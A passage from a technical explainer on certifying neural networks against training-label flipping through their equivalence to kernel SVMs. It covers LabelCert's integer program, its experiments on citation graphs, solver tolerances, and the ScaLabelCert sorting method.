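If the starting output is zero, this is kernel regression with a ridge penalty λ. (Clerico and Guedj average the loss over the $m$ points, which turns the ridge term into $m\lambda$.) If it is not zero, a stronger penalty holds the network closer to its random start, which makes the problem worse. With λ = 2 in the example above, the kernel-regression score halves to 0.236, and the share of networks that predict the negative class rises to about 39%.

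### The soft-margin loss

For the SVM, it helps to write the same kind of equation for the kernel method first. The SVM's score is $p(x)=\langle\beta,\Phi(x)\rangle$, and its objective is

$$\frac12\|\beta\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,p(x_i)\big).$$

The hinge loss has a kink at $y_ip(x_i)=1$, so training follows a subgradient, which uses one of the admissible slopes at the kink. Under gradient flow, $\beta$ shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, and each point short of the margin pushes it by $C y_i\Phi(x_i)$. Taking the inner product with $\Phi(x)$ gives

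$$\frac{dp_\tau(x)}{d\tau}=-p_\tau(x)+C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[y_i\,p_\tau(x_i)<1\big]\,y_i\,Q(x,x_i).$$

Chen and colleagues obtain the same equation for a network by penalising only its output weights. The network's output is $f(x)=\langle b,g(x)\rangle$, where $g(x)$ is the signal from the last hidden layer and $b$ holds the output weights. The training loss is $\frac12\|b\|^2$ plus the same hinge term. The penalty changes $b$ at rate $-b$, and so changes the output at rate $-\langle b,g(x)\rangle=-f(x)$. This is exact at any width because the output is linear in $b$. The hinge term acts on all layers, so it contributes the full tangent kernel. If that kernel is constant and equal to the NTK, the network and the SVM follow the same equation.

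The extra term also removes the starting function. The solution is

$$f_\tau(x)=e^{-\tau}f_0(x)+\int_0^\tau e^{-(\tau-s)}\,C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[y_if_s(x_i)<1\big]\,y_i\,Q(x,x_i)\,ds,$$

so less than 1% of $f_0$ remains after five units of time. What is left is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\sum_i y_i\alpha_iQ(x,x_i)$. Chen and colleagues write the weights as either 0 or C, on the assumption that the set of points short of the margin eventually stops changing. A point can also come to rest exactly on the margin with a weight in between. With a single training point, a kernel value of 2, a label of +1 and C = 1, the hinge term pushes the score towards 2. Above 1 the push stops and the score decays, so it settles at 1, where the push acts half of the time and the weight is 0.5. With C = 0.1, the score settles at 0.2 and the weight is C. If C is small enough, every training point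 has weight C, a simplification that makes large datasets tractable.

Chen and colleagues extend the argument from the hinge loss to the squared loss, which gives kernel ridge regression, and to the logistic loss, which gives regularised logistic regression. They also prove that the soft-margin loss approaches its minimum at least as fast as $e^{-2\tau}$ if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is at least 2/C. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues average 2, so the smallest is at most 2 and the guarantee can apply only if C is at least 1.

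### The dual problem and its unique prediction

Certificates work with the SVM's dual problem, which has one variable per training point. At the minimum of the objective above, the penalty's gradient balances the hinge term's, so $\beta=\sum_i y_i\alpha_i\Phi(x_i)$ with every $\alpha_i$ between 0 and C. Finding these weights is equivalent to solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\;-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_iy_j\alpha_i\alpha_jQ_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C .$$

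Without a bias, each SVM variable $\alpha_i$ has only its own limits, whereas an unpenalised bias adds the constraint $\sum_iy_i\alpha_i=0$, which involves all the variables. Chen and colleagues point out that one can include a bias by adding a constant feature of 1 to $\Phi$. This adds 1 to every kernel value and penalises the bias along with the other weights.

The dual variables may not be unique. Suppose the training set contains the same point twice, both times with the label +1, with a kernel value of 2 and C = 1. The objective depends only on $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$, which is 0.5 at the minimum. The pairs (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) are all optimal, and each gives a score of 0.471 to a test point 60° away.

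The SVM's prediction is unique because its weights $\beta$ are unique. The penalty $\frac12\|\beta\|^2$ is strictly convex and the hinge term is convex, so if there were two different minimisers, their midpoint would have a lower objective, which is impossible. Every optimal $\alpha$ therefore gives the same $\beta$ and the same score at every test point, as Gosch and colleagues note, citing Burges and Crisp (1999). If several classifiers were equally optimal, an attack could seem to succeed only because the solver had returned a different one. Kernel regression also has a unique solution if λ is positive, because $Q+\lambda I$ is then invertible.

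### Does the kernel survive weight decay?

Chen and colleagues prove that the kernel is constant within a fixed distance of the starting weights, but not that training stays within that distance. Whether it does is doubtful, because a penalty shrinks the output weights towards zero.

Suppose that the output weights start as standard Gaussian draws, as the NTK's scaling requires, and that the penalty is half their squared length. The vector of output weights then has a length of about $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is now the width of the last hidden layer, and the penalty shrinks it by a factor of $e^{-\tau}$. The distance moved grows with the width and eventually exceeds any fixed R. The kernel changes as well. Every gradient that reaches the hidden layers passes through the output weights, so the hidden layers' contribution to the kernel is proportional to the mean square of those weights. With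 one hidden ReLU layer and inputs of length 1 whose angle has cosine $u$, the kernel at time $\tau$ is

$$Q^{(\tau)}=e^{-2\tau}\,u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u).$$

Once the first part vanishes, only the second part, the Gaussian process kernel, remains. The output then follows the equation of an SVM with that kernel and converges to its unique solution. The same holds for deeper networks, where $\Theta^{(L-1)}\dot\Sigma^{(L)}$ vanishes and $\Sigma^{(L)}$ remains. In the limit, a network trained to convergence in this way therefore matches the SVM for a network whose hidden layers were never trained.

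Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because the hidden layers' part of the kernel fades as $e^{-2\tau}$, faster than the starting function, which fades as $e^{-\tau}$. The difference between the two kernels can also change the predicted class. With one training point labelled +1, a test point 120° away and C = 1, the SVM gives the test point a score of −0.029 with the NTK and +0.109 with the Gaussian process kernel, so a certificate based on the NTK would prove the robustness of the wrong class.

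Chen and colleagues define the penalty for rescaled output weights, $b=a/\sqrt{k}$, where $a$ holds the standard Gaussian ones. The vector $b$ has a length of about 1, so it moves only a short distance when it shrinks to zero. But the theorem about the Hessian applies to the original weights, and gradient descent on neither set of weights gives both the term $-f$ and a constant NTK. If it adjusts $b$, the penalty adds $-f$ as intended, but the output layer's part of the kernel becomes $k$ times larger and dominates the rest. If it adjusts $a$, the kernel is the NTK, but the penalty adds only $-f/k$. At a width of 10,000, the starting function would then take on the order of 10,000 units of time to decay. Chen and colleagues note that the penalty's derivative with respect to the original weights vanishes as the width grows.

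Penalising all the weights, as weight decay usually does, has a more drastic effect. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, analyse a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on infinitely wide ReLU networks. For a network with $L$ hidden layers and no biases, the penalty adds $-(L+1)\lambda f$ to the dynamics and shrinks the whole kernel as $e^{-2L\lambda\tau}$. The network first learns much as a linear model would, but after a time of order 1/λ its output decays to zero. Their derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks by Dyer and Gur-Ari. Aitken and Gur-Ari have proved the conjecture for polynomial activations, and numerical checks support it for common ones. In an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, the training loss followed the predicted curve until late in training. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari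 attribute the later deviation to the network's finite width. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) confirms that the output collapses to zero under NTK scaling, and finds that a scaling that permits feature learning can prevent the collapse.

The penalty on distance from the starting weights avoids these problems. In the linear model, let $\beta=\theta-\theta_0$ and $\Phi(x)=\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$. If the starting output is zero, the network's score is $\langle\beta,\Phi(x)\rangle$, and the training loss

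$$\frac12\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,1-y_if_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

is exactly the SVM's objective. The weights also provably stay close to their starting values, by an argument that Clerico and Guedj use for general losses. Gradient flow never increases the training loss. With a starting output of zero, each training point has a hinge loss of 1, so the training loss starts at $Cm$ and the weights can move at most $\sqrt{2Cm}$. For 20 training points and C = 0.01, that is 0.63, whatever the width. The bound is also the same for every labelling an attacker could choose, because a score of zero has a hinge loss of 1 under either label.

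This repair still requires some technical conditions. Clerico and Guedj let the layers become wide one after another and require a smooth activation function. Chen and colleagues assume that each layer is twice differentiable, and ReLU satisfies neither smoothness condition.

The table compares the penalties in the infinite-width limit, with the penalty strength set to 1. The weights start as standard Gaussian draws, and gradient flow adjusts them directly.

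| Penalty | Term added to the dynamics | Kernel during training | Result with the hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared length of the output weights | $-f$ | Hidden layers' part fades as $e^{-2\tau}$ | SVM with the Gaussian process kernel |
| The same, divided by the width $k$ | $-f/k$ | Constant over any fixed time | Penalty has no effect in any fixed time |
| Half the squared length of all weights | $-(L+1)f$ | Fades as $e^{-2L\tau}$ | Output decays to zero |
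| Half the squared distance from the start | $-(f-f_0)$ | Constant | SVM with the NTK, if $f_0=0$ |

Gosch and colleagues and Sabanayagam and colleagues both use the equivalence from Chen and colleagues and write the penalty on the output weights alone. Their optimisation problems still give valid proofs about the SVM, but the calculations above show that these proofs transfer to a network trained with a penalty on distance from its starting weights. A certificate for a network trained to convergence with decay on standard Gaussian output weights would need the Gaussian process kernel.

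### What "deterministic" means here

The training set, architecture and C fully determine the limiting SVM, because the kernel comes from a formula and the convex problem has one solution. A proof that no allowed attack changes the SVM's prediction therefore holds with certainty.

A trained network is random because its starting weights are random. If its starting output is neither zero nor subtracted, its final output can remain random even at infinite width, as the squared-loss example showed. If the output is centred and the other conditions hold, every infinitely wide network gives the same classifier. For networks of finite width, the guarantee holds with high probability over the random draw of the starting weights. This probability doesn't involve any randomness in the attack, because the certificate covers the worst attack.

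Sabanayagam and colleagues describe their guarantees as holding in expectation over initialisations, in contrast to certificates for one fixed set of weights. The expectation refers to the kernel, which is an average over random weights. The SVM's score depends non-linearly on the kernel, so it need not equal the average score of many finite networks. Certifying a particular saved network would also require showing that the network is close to the infinite-width limit.

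Chen and colleagues also prove a result for networks of finite width. For losses such as the hinge loss, any network trained by gradient flow with their penalty is a weighted sum of kernel-like functions, one per training point. But each of these functions averages the changing tangent kernel over the course of training, weighted by the slope of the loss, so an attacker who flips a label changes the function. A certifier would therefore have to retrain the network for every possible attack, which is unnecessary in the infinite-width limit.

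### A checklist for the training procedure

Before applying a kernel certificate to a network, a user should check five features of how it was trained.

- **Loss.** The hinge loss corresponds to an SVM and the squared loss to kernel regression. A sum over training points and an average over them lead to different values of C or λ. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues averaged the hinge loss over 128 images with a penalty strength of 0.001, which is equivalent to 0.128 with a summed loss, or C ≈ 7.8.

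- **Penalty.** It should act on the distance from the starting weights, and the starting output should be zero or subtracted. Centring does not combine well with ordinary decay of the output weights. The decay pulls the original output towards zero, so it pulls the centred output towards $-f_0$ and brings the random function back with the opposite sign.

- **Step size.** For the squared loss, gradient descent on the linear model converges if the step is smaller than 2 divided by the sum of λ and the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. With 20 inputs of length 1 and one hidden ReLU layer, that eigenvalue is at most 40, so a step just under 0.05 is safe when λ is close to zero. With the hinge loss, a constant step can leave the score oscillating around the solution. In the single-point example with C = 1, a step of 0.1 keeps the score moving between about 0.9 and 1.1. Smaller steps towards the end of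 training reduce the oscillation.

- **Stopping time.** With a distance penalty of strength λ, the slowest parts of the error shrink roughly as $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so training should last several multiples of 1/λ. For the squared loss, a certifier can account for earlier stopping exactly. With a starting output of zero, the score at time $\tau$ is $Q_t(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}(I-e^{-(Q+\lambda I)\tau})\,y$, which is still linear in the labels.

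- **Scaling.** The common alternative of drawing the weights with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of units feeding the layer, changes the effect of a given penalty. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that ordinary L2 regularisation helped finite networks more under NTK scaling, by up to 6%, and reproduces its effect in the standard scaling by multiplying each layer's penalty by $n$. A distance penalty needs the same factor, and the layer's learning rate has to be divided by $n$ to reproduce the NTK's dynamics.

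## Certifying against flipped labels with integer programming

With an SVM in place of the trained network, the problem nested inside the attacker's problem is convex. The attacker's problem is still bilevel, and standard solvers cannot handle it in that form. Sabanayagam and colleagues rewrite it as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They presented the method, LabelCert, at ICLR 2025 as the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack.

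### The attack on an SVM

Let $\hat y_t$ be the class, +1 or −1, that the SVM trained on clean labels predicts for test point $t$, and let $S(\tilde y)$ be the set of optimal dual variables for the labels $\tilde y$. The worst-case margin is the solution of

$$\min_{\tilde y\in A(y),\;\alpha\in S(\tilde y)}\;\hat y_t\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q_{ti}\,\alpha_i\,\tilde y_i.$$

The condition $\alpha\in S(\tilde y)$ means that the SVM is retrained for each candidate labelling. A small example shows why this is necessary. Suppose three training points lie on the unit circle at −30°, 30° and 90°, with labels +1, +1 and −1, and the test point lies at 0°. The kernel is that of a network with one hidden ReLU layer, and C = 0.5.

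| Flipped label | Test score with the old weights | Weights after retraining | Test score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.04 |
| First | 0.24 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Second | −0.56 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Third | 1.36 | 0.5, 0.03, 0.5 | 1.01 |

Flipping the first label is the worst attack because retraining doubles that point's weight, though the flip seems harmless under the old weights. With one flip allowed, the worst-case margin is −0.16, so the prediction is not robust.

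### Replacing training with its optimality conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are a list of equations and inequalities. For the SVM's dual problem, every optimal solution satisfies them and no other point does. They introduce two extra variables per training point, $u_i\ge 0$ and $v_i\ge 0$, and require $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ together with

$$\tilde y_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tilde y_j\,\alpha_j\,Q_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\,\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i\,(C-\alpha_i)=0.$$

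The left side of the first equation is the margin of training point $i$, its score times its label. The variable $u_i$ measures how far the margin exceeds 1, and $v_i$ measures how far it falls short. Under the other two equations, known as complementary slackness, a point with a margin above 1 has weight 0 and a point with a margin below 1 has weight C. Only a point with a margin of exactly 1 can have a weight in between.

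Because the dual problem is convex, any point that satisfies the conditions is optimal. To show that every optimal point also satisfies them, Sabanayagam and colleagues use Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly. Setting each $\alpha_i$ to C/2 gives such a point for any labels, so replacing the dual problem with the conditions is valid for every attack. Several sets of weights may be optimal for the same labels, but they all give the same test score.

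### Making the products linear

The problem now has a single level, but it still multiplies unknowns. The objective contains $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$ and the margins contain $\tilde y_i\tilde y_j\alpha_j$. Each label takes only two values and each weight lies between 0 and C, which makes it possible to describe the products exactly with linear inequalities. A new variable $z_i$ stands for $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$, with the constraints

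$$|z_i|\le\alpha_i,\qquad \alpha_i-z_i\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad \alpha_i+z_i\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

If $\tilde y_i=1$, the second inequality requires $z_i\ge\alpha_i$ and the first requires $z_i\le\alpha_i$, so $z_i=\alpha_i$. If $\tilde y_i=-1$, the first and third inequalities give $z_i=-\alpha_i$ in the same way. The remaining products get variables $R_{ij}$, which stand for $\tilde y_i z_j$:

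$$|R_{ij}-z_j|\le C(1-\tilde y_i),\qquad |R_{ij}+z_j|\le C(1+\tilde y_i).$$

For either value of $\tilde y_i$, one of these inequalities fixes $R_{ij}$ and the other adds no constraint. The earlier program of Gosch and colleagues for altered inputs contains products of two continuous variables, which such inequalities cannot describe exactly.

Binary variables $y'_i$ encode the labels through $\tilde y_i=2y'_i-1$. For a budget of $r$ flips, the constraint is $\sum_i(1-y_i\tilde y_i)\le 2r$, because each flipped label adds 2 to the sum and each unchanged label adds 0.

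### Complementary slackness and the big-M constants

Complementary slackness is an either-or rule, and a linear program can express it with two more binary variables per training point. The variable $s_i$ equals 1 if $\alpha_i$ must be 0, and $q_i$ equals 1 if $\alpha_i$ must be C:

$$C\,q_i\le\alpha_i\le C(1-s_i),\qquad u_i\le M_{u_i}s_i,\qquad v_i\le M_{v_i}q_i.$$

If $s_i=0$, $u_i$ has to be 0. If $s_i=1$, $u_i$ can be anything up to $M_{u_i}$, which is known as a big-M constant. A constant that is too large slows the solver and magnifies rounding errors, but one that is too small rules out some real results of training, possibly including a successful attack, so the certificate could be false.

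For bilevel problems in general, safe constants are hard to find, but here the kernel provides them. No weight exceeds C, so the margin of training point $i$ lies between $-C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$ and $+C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore set

$$M_{u_i}=C\sum_{j=1}^{m}|Q_{ij}|-1,\qquad M_{v_i}=C\sum_{j=1}^{m}|Q_{ij}|+1.$$

They describe these as the tightest possible values, but both can be smaller. If $u_i$ is positive, then $\alpha_i=0$ and point $i$ adds nothing to its own margin, so $M_{u_i}$ can drop by $CQ_{ii}$. If $v_i$ is positive, then $\alpha_i=C$ and the point raises its own margin by $CQ_{ii}$, whereas the formula counts it as lowering the margin by that amount. $M_{v_i}$ can therefore drop by $2CQ_{ii}$. For the first training point in the example, this lowers $M_{v_i}$ from 2.5 to 0.5, which is exactly the shortfall that flipping its label produces. The larger constants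 are still valid, so the published results stand, but smaller ones could make the solver faster.

If $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$ is at most 1 for every training point $i$, then no margin can exceed 1 and all the weights equal $C$, whatever the labels. With 20 inputs of length 1 and the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, this condition always holds for $C$ up to 0.025. Mohgaonkar and colleagues base a polynomial-time certificate on this special case.

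### Why the sign decides

These steps neither add nor remove possible results of training on the attacker's labels, so the optimum of the integer program is the SVM's true worst-case margin. A positive optimum certifies the prediction. If the optimum is negative, the solution includes the labels of a successful attack, which anyone can confirm by retraining the SVM on them. Sabanayagam and colleagues count a margin of exactly zero as a changed prediction. If a step had allowed results that training could not produce, a positive optimum would still prove robustness, but a negative one would not prove that an attack exists.

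Each run of the program checks only one budget, so to find a test point's certified radius, a user has to raise the budget until the optimum is no longer positive. The size of the margin is not useful for comparing robustness across models, because it depends on C and the scale of the kernel.

### Size of the program and the collective version

For $m$ training labels, the program has $3m$ binary variables, because each point has a label and two either-or variables. With 20 labels, it has 60 binary variables and 400 continuous variables $R_{ij}$. Solvers usually handle such problems by branch and bound. They first allow every binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum is a lower bound on the true optimum. They then fix individual variables at 0 and at 1, recompute the bound for each case, and discard cases that cannot beat the best attack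 found so far. In the worst case, the solving time still grows exponentially with the number of binary variables, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred labels.

The collective version looks for one labelling that changes as many test predictions as possible. It keeps all the constraints and adds a binary variable $c_t$ for each test point, which equals 1 if the prediction changes. For a test point with a positive clean score, the link between $c_t$ and the new score $p_t$ is

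$$p_t\le h_t(1-c_t),\qquad p_t\ge -h_t\,c_t,\qquad h_t=C\sum_{i=1}^{m}|Q_{ti}|.$$

If $c_t=1$, the score must be zero or negative, and if $c_t=0$, it must be zero or positive. The signs are reversed for points with a negative clean score. The solver maximises the sum of all $c_t$, and the share of predictions left unchanged is the collective certified ratio. With 20 labels and 50 test points, the program has 110 binary variables.

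### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, Sabanayagam and colleagues train one SVM per class to separate it from the others, and they predict the class with the highest score. Changing a training point's class flips its label in two of these SVMs. The exact program contains the optimality conditions of all $K$ SVMs and constraints that give each training point exactly one class. It minimises the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. Selecting that highest score takes $K-1$ further binary variables, which brings the number of binary variables to $3Km+K-1$.

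A relaxed version solves a separate two-class program for each SVM to find the lowest score an attacker can give the predicted class and the highest they can give each rival. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every rival's highest, the prediction is robust. This certificate is sound but incomplete, because it lets the attacker use the full budget on each SVM and flip different labels for each.

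Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two versions on Citeseer, a citation network with six classes, using 20 labelled nodes per class. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the exact figure before the relaxed one. GCN is a graph convolutional network, and SGC is the same network without its ReLU. The last two models are graph convolutional networks with skip connections, which carry signals past layers. The attack budgets of 1%, 2% and 3% allow one, two and three flipped labels out of 120.

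| Model | No attack | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 66.0 | 10.7 / 10.7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SGC | 65.3 | 35.3 / 34.7 | 9.3 / 8.7 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| GCN Skip-α | 63.3 | 20.0 / 20.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 |
| GCN Skip-PC | 66.7 | 20.3 / 20.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 / 0 |

The largest gap is 0.6 percentage points. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that the best attack usually relabels points of the predicted class as the runner-up class. Those flips both lower the predicted class's score and raise the runner-up's, so extra freedom in the other SVMs hardly matters. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the comparison covers only one dataset.

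The relaxed version is also much faster. On the seven-class Cora-ML network, the exact program was too slow to use, while the relaxed one took about 20 minutes per test point on average and up to six hours in rare cases. The exact program for Cora-ML has fewer binary variables than the one for Citeseer (1,476 versus 2,165), and Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute its difficulty to larger values of C, which were 0.003 or 0.004 on Cora-ML and 0.0001 on Citeseer. At C = 0.0001, all the weights are fixed at C unless the absolute values in some row of the kernel matrix add up to more than 10,000, which may be why the Citeseer program was easier to solve.

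### The experiments

Most of the experiments use two-class problems with 10 labelled nodes per class. Sabanayagam and colleagues extracted the two largest classes from Cora-ML, Citeseer and three other graphs. They also used Polblogs, a network of political blogs, and two kinds of synthetic graph with 200 nodes. They tested seven graph models and a fully connected network, which classifies each node from its own features and ignores the links. They computed all the results for infinite width, using the commercial solver Gurobi, and averaged the two-class results over five random seeds.

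They chose C by cross-validation, and the certificate treats that value as fixed. Labels flipped before tuning could also change the choice of C, and the certificate does not cover this.

Their budgets of 5%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the 20 labels correspond to one, two, six and ten flips.

On the two-class version of Cora-ML, one flipped label reduces the fully connected network's certified accuracy to 22.7%. The best graph model, APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the links as PageRank does, reaches 79.1%. GraphSAGE, another graph model, reaches 52.8%. The fully connected network is also the least accurate model without any attack, so part of the gap is ordinary error. At four flips, the sample-wise certificate covers no test points for any model, because each point has some set of four flips that changes its prediction. On two-class Citeseer, the same happens at three flips.

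The collective results are much higher. The table gives the certified ratio in percent on two-class Cora-ML, for samples of 50 test nodes.

| Model | 1 flip | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 66.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| APPNP | 89.6 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 0.4 |

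An attacker who can flip four labels can change any single prediction of the fully connected network, but no single set of four flips can change more than 61.2% of the predictions. The choice of certificate can also change which model looks best. At two flips, APPNP has the highest sample-wise certified accuracy, while SGC has the highest collective ratio.

At ten flips, the fully connected network has the highest ratio. The ratio also counts wrong predictions that stay the same, so a high ratio does not make this network the best choice. If the attacker flips all 20 labels, every model's ratio is zero because every score changes sign.

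Across the datasets, SGC ranks on average at least as high as GCN, so removing the ReLU does not seem to hurt robustness to label flips and often helps. Extra depth mostly reduces robustness. Using more graph information improves it at small and intermediate budgets and reduces it at large ones.

### The plateau

On Cora-ML, the collective ratio falls steeply over the first two or three flips and then barely changes until about six. GCN's ratio drops 30.8 points between one flip and two and does not change between four and five. This pattern is strongest on Polblogs, where GCN's ratio is 73.2% at one flip, 42.4% at two, 42.0% from three to six, and 4.4% at ten. The pattern is much weaker on Citeseer.

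Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain this plateau, though they could produce it on synthetic graphs by adding more links. Polblogs has no node features, so they suspect that the effect is stronger when the features carry less information than the graph. But the graph cannot be the whole explanation, because the fully connected network has a similar plateau on one kind of synthetic data, with 43.8% at three flips and 43.4% at four.

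The plateau may arise because a few flips are enough to push nearly all test points into the same class. Predictions already in that class would not change, and further flips would achieve little until there were enough to reverse those predictions too. The plateau would then lie near the share of test points originally predicted to be in the smaller class. That share is below 50%, as are the flat stretches on Cora-ML and Polblogs. Checking which predictions survive the worst attack would test this explanation. It doesn't fit every curve, since SGC on the same synthetic data falls from 82.3% at three flips to 27.6% at six without levelling off.

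### Run times and time-outs

For the two-class citation networks, certifying one test point took between a few seconds and a few minutes and needed less than 2 gigabytes of memory. Two-class Cora-ML has 1,225 unlabelled nodes, so at one minute each, certifying them all for a single budget would take about 20 hours on one machine. The collective certificates took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days in rare cases, and needed as much as 25 gigabytes of memory.

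Exhaustive enumeration is practical for an SVM with 20 training points, even with six flips, although Sabanayagam and colleagues dismiss it as infeasible beyond one or two. Only 60,460 labellings have at most six flips, and at a hundredth of a second per SVM, training on all of them would take about ten minutes. These SVMs would give the certificate for every test point, as well as the collective one. The integer program becomes necessary as the number of labels grows. With 40 labels and the same 30% budget, there are about 9 billion labellings, which would take almost three years at that speed.

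A solver that runs out of time still returns the best attack it has found and a lower bound on the worst-case margin. A test point is then undecided only if the bound is not positive and the attack does not change the prediction. Such a point has to count as uncertified, so the certificate is no longer exact for it. In the collective version, the solver's upper bound on the number of changed predictions gives a lower bound on the certified ratio. Sabanayagam and colleagues report neither a time limit nor the solver's tolerances.

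### Rounding errors

Even a completed run is subject to rounding. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver accepts values for integer variables that are close enough to whole numbers, and by default it allows constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$. Gurobi advises users to avoid large big-M constants.

The either-or constraints illustrate the reason for that advice. If the solver accepts $s_i=10^{-5}$ as zero and $M_{u_i}$ is a million, then $u_i$ can be as large as 10 when it should be 0. With C = 0.1 and kernel values that add up to 20, LabelCert's $M_{u_i}$ is only 1, and the error is negligible. Very small values of C can cause a different problem. At C = 0.0001, a violation of $10^{-6}$ is 1% of the largest allowed weight. Expressing the weights as multiples of C would avoid this.

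Violations of this kind give the attacker slightly too much freedom, so on their own they make the certificate more cautious. Errors in the solver's bounds are more serious, because they can lead the solver to discard a case that contains a successful attack. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* states that the developers cannot prove mathematically that a returned solution is truly optimal. So although LabelCert's formulation is exact, a "robust" verdict from such a solver is not strictly a proof, and a user should not trust a positive margin smaller than the likely numerical error.

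A "not robust" verdict is easy to check by retraining the SVM on the attacker's labels. For a "robust" verdict, *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) proposes a file format in which a solver can record the steps behind its result for a separate program to verify. With only 20 labels, it would be simpler to retrain on every allowed labelling.

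## Certifying large datasets against flipped labels

LabelCert's integer program is practical for at most a few hundred labels. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training labels, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Mohgaonkar and colleagues reached that scale in April 2026 with a method called ScaLabelCert. They regularise the SVM so strongly that label flips no longer change its dual variables. They can then find the worst attack on a test point by sorting a list of numbers.

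### A small C makes all the weights equal

The method rests on a theorem about the SVM's dual problem. Suppose that C times the largest absolute row sum of the kernel matrix is at most 1:

$$C\,\max_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|Q_{ij}|\le 1 .$$

Then every dual variable equals C, whatever the labels.

The proof starts from the derivative of the dual objective with respect to one weight:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha_i}\Big(-\sum_{k}\alpha_k+\frac12\sum_{k,j}y_ky_j\alpha_k\alpha_jQ_{kj}\Big)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}y_iy_j\alpha_jQ_{ij}-1 .$$

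Each product of labels is +1 or −1, and no weight exceeds C, so the sum on the right is at most $C\sum_j|Q_{ij}|$. By assumption this bound is at most 1, so the derivative is never positive. Starting from any allowed weights, raising them to C one after another therefore never increases the objective, so setting every weight to C is optimal. If a derivative is zero, other weights may also be optimal, but every optimal solution gives the same scores.

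The sum in the derivative is the margin of training point $i$. This margin never exceeds 1, so each point has the maximum weight in the classifier, no matter how well the classifier already fits it.

No larger C would work for every labelling. If row $i$ breaks the condition, labelling each training point $j$ with the sign of $Q_{ij}$ gives point $i$ a margin above 1 when all weights are at C, so the equal weights are not optimal.

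With equal weights, the score of a test point after an attack is

$$p_t=C\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tilde y_i\,Q_{ti}.$$

The factor C does not affect the sign, so every C that meets the condition gives the same predictions. A user can choose C without computing the row sums. For $m$ inputs of length 1 and the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, no kernel value exceeds 2, so C = 1/(2m) is small enough.

The result also describes how the wide network trains. If the network's starting output is zero and its kernel is constant, every training point stays short of the margin, and gradient flow on the regularised loss gives

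$$f_\tau(x)=(1-e^{-\tau})\,C\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,Q(x,x_i).$$

Training fixes the predicted classes at the start and afterwards only scales the output, so a single small gradient step would give the same classifier.

### Flipping the largest contributions first

For a test point $t$ with predicted class $\hat y_t$, let $a_i=\hat y_t\,y_i\,Q_{ti}$ be the contribution of training point $i$ to the prediction. The total $S=\sum_i a_i$ is positive. Flipping label $i$ negates $a_i$ and lowers $S$ by $2a_i$, so flipping a set of labels changes the prediction if their contributions add up to more than $S/2$.

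The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute all the contributions and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Add them up in that order until the sum exceeds $S/2$.
3. Subtract 1 from the number of labels used. The result is the certified radius.

No choice of $k$ labels has a larger sum than the top $k$, so if the top $k$ are not enough, no other $k$ labels are. The attack is therefore optimal and the certificate is exact. Sorting takes on the order of $m\log m$ operations and adding takes $m$. One run gives the certified radius, whereas LabelCert must solve a new program for every budget.

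The two methods treat ties differently. Mohgaonkar and colleagues count a prediction as changed only when the total becomes negative, while LabelCert also counts a total of exactly zero. Stopping as soon as the sum reaches $S/2$ would match LabelCert. Rounding matters only if the sum is extremely close to $S/2$, and the solver tolerances that complicate an integer program do not apply.

One example uses six training points on the unit circle, a test point at 0°, and the kernel of a network with one hidden ReLU layer.

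| Training point | Label | Kernel value with test point | Contribution | Absolute row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | +1 | 1.603 | 1.603 | 3.58 |
| 30° | +1 | 1.603 | 1.603 | 5.94 |
| 60° | +1 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 6.52 |
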